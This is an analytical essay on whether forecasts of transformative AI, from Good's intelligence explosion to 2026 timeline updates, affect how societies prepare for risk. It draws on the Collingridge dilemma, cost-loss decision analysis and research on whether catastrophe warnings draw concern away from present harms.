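# Do forecasts of transformative technological change affect how societies prepare for risk?

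## What is being forecast, and what does it mean to prepare?

A forecast of transformative technological change is a claim that, by a certain time, some technology will change society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Most such forecasts today concern artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters often want governments to prepare by writing laws, funding research or building institutions. Critics reply that these forecasts draw attention away from harms AI already causes, leave people passive, or serve the companies that sell the technology. Defenders answer that protective measures can take years to work, and that nobody starts early without some idea of what is coming. Much of this disagreement is about how people and institutions respond to forecasts, which researchers can study.

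Writers on the subject use several names for the AI they expect. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds them. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, as any AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

### The singularity as promise and as warning

The best-known forecast of this kind is the technological singularity, a hypothetical point after which people can no longer control or predict technological growth. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The statistician I. J. Good later described how this could happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing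 machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called this runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Good (1966) presented the idea as a hope. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, began: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

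The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew much darker conclusions from the same argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he quoted Good's passage on the explosion without its hopeful opening line and complained that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences". He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed human extinction as one possible result, though the same paper also describes a possible golden age with something close to immortality.

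Vinge argued that work towards the singularity would continue even if every government feared it, because automation brings such military and economic advantages that a country that bans it only lets another get there first. But he also held that people could set the "initial conditions" and so make the outcome better or worse. A reader might conclude that preparation is useless, or that early preparation is worth a great deal. These conclusions differ in what risk communication researchers call efficacy, the belief that an action works and that one can carry it out.

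The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Extrapolating from the exponential growth of computing power, he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024. Kurzweil called the coming period neither utopian nor dystopian, but his readers found in it a hope of escaping death. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first wanted to speed up the singularity. He soon came to doubt that high intelligence would make a machine benevolent. He still expected superintelligence, but he began working on how to make it safe.

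The intelligence-explosion argument spread widely without agreement among experts. In a 2017 survey of authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, 29% called the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 50% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The survey predates the current generation of AI systems.

### Forecasts, scenarios and narratives

Public debate tends to run together statements about the future that differ in how anyone could check them.

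A forecast is a claim about what will happen and when, ideally with a probability. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, and it should spread probability over a range of years. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Anyone can check on 1 January 2028 whether it has. A single result cannot refute a probability, but over many forecasts one can see whether events that a forecaster put at 50% happened about half the time.

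A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (2025), in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues narrate the arrival of superhuman AI and offer two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". They present the story as their best guess and also as "one of many possible futures". Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if a particular one is unlikely. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, and the effect compounds quickly. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full.

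The year in the title caused a further misunderstanding. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a later note that 2027 had been their mode, the most likely single year, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave a 50% chance, were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster assigns 8% to 2026, 15% to 2027, 13% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030. A reader who treats the mode as a deadline will overestimate the forecaster's confidence.

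A narrative is a widely repeated account of where technology is heading, with or without dates and probabilities. In 2026 the narrative about the singularity changed from predicting it to claiming it had begun. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the head of OpenAI held this view, and that an expert doubted that a recent break-in by OpenAI's software agents proved it. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture to economists and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. He published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), where he wrote that the early stages of the singularity were evident. By November, *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) attributed a similar claim to Silicon Valley's leaders in general, in which "singularity" now meant a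 turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up.

The claim that change now outpaces people is looser than Vinge's idea of the singularity. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. The looser claim sets no date or threshold, so it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove it. Clark's lecture also contained a forecast. According to *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), an article by the news agency Report relaying Reuters, he cited an internal Anthropic model in which US output could, under certain conditions, grow by almost 50% by 2030. He told the same audience to expect "great wealth and potentially great peril", a pairing Vinge also made.

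### How far the dates differ in 2026

The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts milestones inside AI companies. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in the spring, gave dates for the "automated coder" milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave slightly earlier dates again.

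The November update concerned a higher milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now expected it in 2027. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a multiple that large by November had been less than 4%. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors.

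The slower dates come from a larger and more varied group. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others between 20 April and 11 May, along with superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

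| Forecaster, 2026 | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Not clearly stated |
| Lifland, April | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | Not clearly stated |
| Halstead, August | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
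| AI Futures Project, November | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May | AGI, by the panel's agreement | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, April–May | AGI, by the panel's agreement | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |

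The two groups define their targets differently, so the gap between 2028 and 2050 doesn't directly measure their disagreement. The 2028 forecast is for an automated coder, which replaces one occupation inside one kind of company, while the panel's 2050 forecast is for AGI that beats strong professionals in every office job at a tolerable price. The panel's date also assumes that AGI comes this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, which pushes the unconditional median to some time in the 2050s.

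The forecasts still disagree after these corrections. The AI Futures milestone closest to the panel's AGI is AI that can do all white-collar work, which the project also describes as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That requires higher performance than the panel's definition, yet the project gives it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel implies about a 20% chance by 2039 for something easier in most respects. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the panel answered half a year before METR's estimate. The panel's short-range forecasts were cautious. Its experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, and a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

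Others think the fast forecasters are misreading their data. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cited records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. By his account, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five groups of experts, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none was especially reliable.

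A forecaster who thinks AGI is decades away can still expect AI to change society greatly before then. On average, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would be as large as that of agriculture or the rise of humankind. Someone deciding what to prepare for may care more about that probability than about when AGI arrives.

### Preparation as a chain

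Preparedness consists of measures, in place before an event, that reduce the harm it does. Several steps lie between a forecast and that reduction in harm. For example, if forecasters predict that a river will probably flood a town within ten years, residents have to hear of the forecast (awareness), worry about the flood (concern), and support building a flood wall, including the tax that pays for it (support for policy). The council has to prioritize the wall over its other business (a place on the political agenda), then vote the funds and make an office responsible for the work (money and institutions). Finally, the wall has to hold when the river floods (harm reduced).

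Researchers need different methods at each step. They can measure awareness, concern and stated support with surveys and experiments. They count hearings, speeches and bills to track the agenda, and read budgets, staff lists and statutes to study the step after that. Reduced harm is the hardest to show, because doing so usually requires a real event and a comparison with a place that did not prepare.

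Evidence about one link is therefore weak evidence about the next. People can worry about far more dangers than they would pay to reduce, majorities may favour dozens of measures that a legislature has no time to consider, and money can go to the wrong measure. An experiment in which a forecast fails to change public opinion also does not rule out an effect on institutions, because officials sometimes act on expert advice when there is hardly any public concern.

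*AI 2027* seems to have predicted the pace of AI progress better than the responses of the public and China's government. When the AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* scenario in August 2026, it judged that AI progress had run at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The scenario's biggest error concerned how prominent AI is in people's minds. The survey used for grading showed no rise, although the graders suspected that they had chosen a poor measure. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario had predicted would happen by mid-2026.

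### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton described how a forecast can change the outcome it predicts in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his example, a rumour spreads that a financially sound bank will fail, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because they believed the rumour. Merton also noted the opposite case, in which a forecast fails because people acted on it. He called this a suicidal prophecy, and most writers now call it a self-defeating forecast.

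A forecast about AI could make the outcome it predicts more likely or less likely. Investors who expect AGI soon may put more money into the companies building it, which could bring it sooner. A government that expects a catastrophe may prevent it, and then the outcome is a misleading way to judge the forecaster. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance if nobody acts and a 10% chance if somebody does, and a public warning raises the chance of action from zero to 80%. The overall chance of disaster falls to 20% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%). Most likely no disaster happens, and the forecaster who said 60% looks like an alarmist. There would also be no disaster if the danger had never existed. Telling these two cases apart requires knowing what would have happened without the warning, which nobody observes directly.

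Forecasters can partly protect themselves by stating the conditions their forecasts depend on. In August, the AI Futures Project decided to forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, after finding that its members had assumed different levels of government intervention. In November, Lifland and colleagues attached such a condition to their 2027 date, and in the same post called for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement, which would make the condition false. If governments or companies slow development, nobody will be able to score the forecast, and if they slow it only a little, people could still argue over whether the slowdown was "substantial".

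### The claims in dispute

Critics make four claims about how forecasts of drastic change affect preparation. The distraction hypothesis is that attention to speculative future catastrophes reduces attention to present harms. If so, people who read about AI takeover would afterwards care less about harms such as biased hiring software than people who did not, and regulators would in turn neglect such software. The complacency claim is that people do less about a risk because they expect technology to solve it or expect their own effort to make no difference. Vinge's paper could encourage either expectation.

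The first of the remaining two criticisms is that interested parties distort forecasts. Clark acknowledged this problem in his own case, calling himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it. A forecast can be true even if a company gains from it, so this criticism needs evidence that the forecasts, or the policies that follow from them, differ from what people without a stake would produce. The second is that failed forecasts reduce trust, so the public and officials ignore the next warning, even a sound one. There is some history to examine, since Good's date passed a quarter of a century ago and Vinge's range ends in 2030.

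Defenders of forecasts argue that planners need them because some protective measures take so long to build that it would be too late to start once the danger is obvious. This could be true alongside any of the criticisms, since a forecast that helps a ministry plan might also distract voters or enrich a company. The argument would be false, or at least much weaker, if the same measures were worth taking no matter when the technology arrived.

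## Why might planners need forecasts of drastic change?

The usual case for forecasts begins with the Collingridge dilemma, a problem that technology policy researcher David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government could still change its course cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify interfering. By the time the harms are obvious, so many firms and customers depend on the technology that changing course is slow and expensive. For example, governments began to clean up car exhaust only after millions of dirty cars were on the road.

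Defenders of forecasting argue that some protective measures take a long time to put in place, and that a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves attention even if it is unlikely. If they are right, planners have to act on some estimate of what is coming rather than wait for proof.

### Acting early without knowing much

A forecast could ease the dilemma by supplying some of the missing early knowledge, but Collingridge did not expect forecasts to help much. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, quote his view that a technology's future development "cannot be foreseen in any detail". He instead recommended decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he wanted planners to keep several technical options open, prefer many small units to a few large ones, and choose options with low fixed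 costs when they cannot tell how expensive a mistake would be.

He also described a "hedging circle", in which forecasts can make mistakes harder to correct. Energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast appears to have been right. This self-fulfilling forecast, of the kind Merton described, leaves a country dependent on one type of power station.

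The dilemma is therefore a better argument for acting early than for forecasting. A planner who follows Collingridge still needs some idea of what might happen to decide which options to keep open and what to monitor, but a few different scenarios may be as useful as a forecast with a probability and a date.

The dilemma is also milder in practice than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience in managing environmental and safety risks, during which regulators usually started late and then caught up. The article counts nuclear power among the successes, because engineers could build several layers of protection into a small number of closely watched plants, although Collingridge thought it showed the dilemma at its worst. Pollution from new technologies has often been manageable too, because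 the chemistry was already familiar.

Catching up works only if the damage is gradual and reversible, as the article acknowledges. It also lists risks that have been harder to manage, including those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI seems to fit that description better than it resembles a power station. Planners who expect AI's harms to resemble air pollution can reasonably plan to regulate them as they appear. Planners need forecasts much more if some of the harms would be sudden or permanent.

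Planners also need to act early because protective measures have a lead time, the delay between starting a measure and its taking effect. A town may know what wall it needs and still take five years to build it. New institutions take time as well. The philosopher Huw Price pointed out in 2024 that NASA had bodies with the authority to judge engineers' warnings about the space shuttle, while for AI people were still discussing how to create such bodies. But Collingridge listed long lead times, along with large unit size and heavy capital costs, among the traits of technologies that are hard to correct. A flood wall or a new regulator can have the same traits, so a government will often regret a measure that had to start early if the forecast was wrong.

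### Why an unlikely disaster can matter

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) proposed his title as a slogan for the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He hoped the phrase would become as familiar to scientists and policymakers as "correlation is not causation".

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which launched in January 1986. The day before, Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the O-ring seals for the booster rockets, concluded that launching would be too dangerous. They feared that the seals would fail in the below-freezing temperatures expected at launch. Boisjoly had warned managers of a fatal catastrophe in a memo six months earlier. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait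 until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The seals failed and all seven crew members died.

NASA's managers and engineers had very different ideas of how risky a launch was. The managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that the engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

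Price also borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments examine many healthy people with chest pain so that they miss very few heart attacks, while criminal courts acquit some guilty people so that they convict very few innocent ones. How much evidence each needs before acting depends on which mistake is worse. Price infers that people who want to set aside the risk of human extinction from AI should carry a heavier burden of proof than people who want to examine it.

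*Challenger* is an unusually easy case for his rule. The engineers had worked on the part they expected to fail, understood how it would fail, and knew which launch was at risk. The precaution was simply to wait for warmer weather. Price accepts that the experts who warn about AI are less directly connected to the danger, because nobody has yet built the systems they fear. People also remember the *Challenger* warning because a disaster followed. To judge how reliable such warnings are, one would also have to count the times managers overruled engineers and nothing happened.

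### What protection has to achieve to be worth its cost

Price's slogan leaves out the cost of acting. The cost-loss rule, a standard tool of decision analysis, includes it. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of that loss that a measure would avoid, and *C* the cost of the measure. A planner who cares only about the average result should protect if

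*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

or, put another way, if *p* is greater than *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a measure that would avoid 30% of a $200 billion loss from a disaster. The measure would save $60 billion if the disaster happened, so by Price's rule it is worth buying if the probability of the disaster is above 1/60, or about 1.7%. If the possible loss were a hundred times larger and everything else stayed the same, a probability of about 0.017% would be enough.

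The same formula shows how the Collingridge dilemma affects a planner who waits. As a technology becomes entrenched, controlling it costs more and achieves less. If waiting tripled the cost to $3 billion and halved the share of the loss avoided to 15%, the threshold for justifying the measure would rise from a 1.7% to a 10% chance of disaster, although the government would know more by then.

A forecast is useful for this decision only if it might move the government's estimate across the threshold. If officials already put the probability at 10%, and a panel of forecasters will put it at either 5% or 20%, the officials should buy the measure either way, because both figures are above the threshold. The forecast might still affect how much they spend on something else.

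If officials start with an estimate of 1%, which is below the threshold, they would do nothing without a forecast. The panel has a one-in-six chance of reporting 5% and a five-in-six chance of reporting 0.2%, which averages to their original 1%. If it reports 0.2%, they still do nothing. If it reports 5%, they buy the measure, which avoids $3 billion of expected loss for $1 billion, a gain of $2 billion. The most the government should pay for the forecast is therefore one-sixth of $2 billion, or about $330 million. This assumes that officials trust the panel enough to act on its report. If they would ignore a figure of 5%, even an accurate forecast is worth nothing to them.

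### Why the date matters as well

So far, the measure in the example has worked immediately. Suppose instead that it takes five years to build, and the government can start now or wait five years and decide again. The table shows three invented forecasts with the same 3% total probability of disaster but different timing.

| Forecast | Years 0–5 | Years 5–10 | After year 10 | Covered if work starts now | Covered if work starts in five years |
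|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Middle | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Late | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 2.8% |

Only the probability that falls after the measure starts working counts towards the 1.7% threshold. On the early forecast, that probability is just 0.4% even if work starts now, so the government should look for something quicker, such as an evacuation plan. On the middle forecast, the government should start work now, because if it waits five years, the measure will have almost nothing left to protect against.

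The choice is less obvious under the late forecast, because starting now and starting in five years both clear the threshold. Waiting loses 0.1% of coverage, worth $60 million. In return, the government keeps its $1 billion for five more years, which earns more than $60 million at any interest rate above about 1.2% a year, and it can see better evidence before committing. Waiting is the better choice unless the government doubts that it will reconsider the decision in five years.

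A government that knew only the 3% total could not choose between these responses. This is the best argument for forecasting dates as well as outcomes, but it applies only to measures that take a long time to prepare relative to the uncertainty about the date. If a measure took a month, the government could wait for clearer signs. If it was cheap and useful in every year, the government could buy it without a forecast. The calculation also depends on forecasters being able to tell the three cases apart, which is hard when expert estimates for AI differ by decades.

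### Can tiny probabilities justify anything?

When losses have no upper limit, anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe could use Price's cost-loss rule to demand any precaution. Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, illustrates the problem. A stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises him an enormous reward tomorrow. The man finds this almost impossible to believe, but the stranger can keep raising the promised reward until even a minute chance of receiving it appears to be worth more than the wallet.

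Price thinks the objection is reasonable in general, but replies that planners have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He also says the objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people have claimed are "very far from tiny".

This is a good reply to someone who accepts those probabilities. If informed people put the chance of catastrophe at several per cent, a planner who prepares for it is doing ordinary risk management, not relying on enormous stakes to outweigh a tiny probability. But the argument then depends on the estimates, and so on how experts arrived at them. The reply also fits poorly with Price's suggestion, elsewhere in his article, that commercial aviation could serve as a benchmark. From roughly 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, he gets about one accident in 10 million flights, which he treats as a very crude upper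 limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. Someone who used such a small probability to decide which dangers deserve costly precautions would have to face the mugging objection after all.

At such low probabilities, *r* becomes as uncertain as *p*. A measure meant to prevent one remote catastrophe might make another slightly more likely. For instance, a ban on some line of research could prevent an accident but also prevent the discovery of a vaccine. Planners can hope to tell whether a measure helps when the risk is several per cent and they understand the mechanism fairly well, but they can hardly do so when the risk is one in 10 million and comes from a technology that nobody has built.

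Price also considers the complaint that AI forecasts lack the objective probabilities engineers can use. He answers that the difference is one of degree, since the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and planners regularly work with imprecise numbers drawn from expert judgement. He argues that when a choice cannot be avoided, doing nothing is one of the options and also needs some estimate of the risk. That seems right, although it doesn't settle how far a planner should discount an estimate that experts dispute.

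### When an "if" becomes a "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in *If and Then* (2007) that discussing remote technologies can itself distort people's judgement. He was writing about nanotechnology and about proposals to extend human lifespan or connect brains to machines. He noticed that arguments about these often open with a condition, such as "if people could live indefinitely", and go on to a consequence that seems to demand action now. By the second half of the sentence, the author is treating the condition as a fact. Nordmann called this "foreshortening the conditional".

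One of Nordmann's examples came from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. In 2002 paralysed patients could use such devices to transmit 2 bits a minute, and in 2006 they could transmit 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes, a similar rate of progress might bring the devices up to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that spelling out words by concentrating was a different achievement from communicating thoughts directly, and that no existing trend led from one to the other.

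His practical worry was that ethical concern is a "scarce and valuable resource". He thought public debate about mind-reading machines was drawing attention away from deep-brain stimulation, a treatment in which implanted electrodes already altered patients' movements and moods.

Nordmann accepted some kinds of thinking about the future. He contrasted speculative ethics with the response to global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He wanted people to treat technological visions the same way, by checking how credible the claims are and asking what problem the technology is supposed to solve.

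The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the focus on speculation was a distraction. If ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, she argued, scientists would lose ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical work would never happen. She thought people should concentrate on whatever does most to protect or increase what is valuable, even if it is not current or most likely. She noted that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely event if the harm would be severe enough.

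Roache has the stronger argument about where attention should go, since a planner who considered only likely events would ignore many of the risks that insurance exists to cover. But she deliberately set aside Nordmann's other complaint, that this style of argument makes remote possibilities look more probable than they are. That complaint matters a great deal to someone using the cost-loss rule. In the earlier example, a measure that would avoid $60 billion of loss is worth up to $1.2 billion when the risk is 2%. An official who slips from "if" to "then" treats the disaster as certain and could justify spending the full $60 billion.

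Nordmann's own judgement of what was credible has not entirely held up. He criticized Bostrom's statement that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI involved a "big assumption", which he thought shifted the burden of proof. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, with its later dates, now gives AGI by 2050 a substantial chance. The original inference is still not a good one, because being unable to rule something out is a poor reason for giving it any particular probability. But the panel's estimate suggests that dismissing a possibility as incredible is itself a forecast that can be wrong.

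Grunwald, who has written on the philosophy of nanotechnology, takes a position between the two. He accepts speculation about future technology if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he denies that it counts as applied ethics. On this view, a ministry can use a scenario to see what it might face, but the scenario does not determine what the ministry should do.

### What follows for attention and for policy

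The argument over priorities became much more public in June 2023, when *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Price, the editorial called narratives about existential risk fearmongering and suggested that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

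In their first reply, *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also said the two sets of risks are connected. If addictive algorithms are damaging people's mental health, for example, society will be less able to deal with other threats. In his later article, Price added that because the potential loss is so large, dismissing the concerns of leading AI researchers requires a level of confidence that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to reach. He acknowledged that major figures disagree on the issue.

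Price argues persuasively that a journal that wants people to stop discussing a possible catastrophe needs a strong reason to think it will not happen, and that the existence of other problems is not such a reason. But he and Connelly are too quick to dismiss the concern that these discussions draw attention away from other problems. People can worry about two things and still worry less about each, and Price himself grants that time and money are limited. Experiments can test whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms, and the next section takes up that question. Whether the warnings benefit technology firms is a separate question.

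Studying a danger also usually costs much less than protecting against it. The government in the example could reasonably pay up to $330 million for a forecast before it had any reason to spend $1 billion on the measure itself. So even a fairly low probability of disaster can justify paying researchers to study the danger and officials to follow their work. Other dangers may still deserve priority. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published after the Paris AI summit of 2025, recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks but still make sure they understand the existential risk.

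To justify a policy, its supporters have to show what it would cost and how much loss it would prevent, and a forecast of when AGI will arrive contains neither figure. People who agree on the forecast can therefore support opposite policies. Good and Lifland both expected AI to speed up its own development, but Good wanted it built early and Lifland called for a pause.

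## Do warnings of catastrophe draw concern away from present harms?

In 2023, Price and Connelly rejected the distraction hypothesis, the claim that extinction warnings draw attention away from AI's present harms. At the time, people on both sides of the debate argued mostly from intuition.

In an article for *Noema* magazine that year, the AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors were among the few who explained how distraction might work. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from each other about what deserves it, so a whole society can focus on one danger, such as extinction, and give less scrutiny to others, such as biased software.

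Critics who argue that warnings of catastrophe draw concern away from present harms must assume both that attention is limited and that the attention extinction gains comes from other AI harms. But someone who spends ten minutes reading about AI takeover might otherwise have spent them on football, and might go on to read about biased software because it also concerns AI.

Critics also disagree about who gets distracted. Some mean the public, but Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, was talking about money and legislators' time. A parliament could stop holding hearings on biased software even if the public stayed just as worried about it.

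The complaint predates ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews from the summer of 2020 with 25 scholars who study AI and its future. The scholars thought the usual stories, in which AI either solves everything or takes over, distracted the public from what the technology could do. Chubb and colleagues point out that they studied what these experts believed about the stories. The interviews show that the worry was common among specialists, but not whether it was correct.

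### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists have a similar idea about worry in general. In 1991 Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer argued that people have limited emotional resources for coping with events. Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies responses to climate change, later developed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that when people worry more about one threat, they worry less about others.

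Several older findings fit the hypothesis. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'* (Gregersen, Doran and colleagues, 2022) lists studies in which concern about climate change fell during recessions, after floods, or when people saw a high political risk. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, people became more anxious about nuclear accidents and less anxious about global warming and chemical food additives. Climate Strategies' *How to engage people with climate change* describes surveys of more than 155,000 people in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017, in which concern about climate change fell when unemployment rose.

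Recessions are a poor test of the hypothesis, however. Someone who has just lost a job may care less about climate policy because it looks harder to afford, even if there is no limit on how much people can worry.

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) apply Weber's hypothesis to AI. They call superintelligence a "charismatic" threat because films such as *Terminator* have given it a villain and a plot, and they fear that people will worry too much about it and too little about climate change, which has neither. Their article is an argument and contains no data on people's worries. They support the idea of a limited pool of worry with a passage in which Weber calls a person's *attention* small and finite. Research during the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that attention and worry behave quite differently.

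### What happened to climate concern during the pandemic

The pandemic gave researchers a better test than a recession because it was a frightening new threat that arrived suddenly, for reasons unrelated to climate change. If people have a finite pool of worry, their worry about climate change should have fallen as their worry about the virus rose.

People talked less about climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) analysed every link Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% as the virus spread in spring 2020, recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires and droughts, and then dropped again.

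In Britain, stated concern about climate change hardly changed after COVID-19 arrived. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, answers did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, 55% still called climate change a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, and 33% said the reverse. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" had more than halved, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

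In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues found that as attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. An early poster from the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), reported that people who became more worried about the virus also tended to become more worried about the climate. Psychologists call this affect generalization, meaning that worry about one threat spreads to others.

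Norwegian data support the same conclusion, although climate worry did fall there. Gregersen and colleagues followed 7,998 people from January 2020 to January 2021 and found a small but statistically significant drop in worry about climate change. If worry about the coronavirus had caused the drop, it should have been largest among the people most worried about infection. It was not, among the roughly 2,000 people who answered both sets of questions. Those who worried more about infection were also slightly more worried about the climate. But few Norwegians were very afraid of catching the virus themselves, so Norway was a weak test of whether an overwhelming new fear would reduce worry about climate change.

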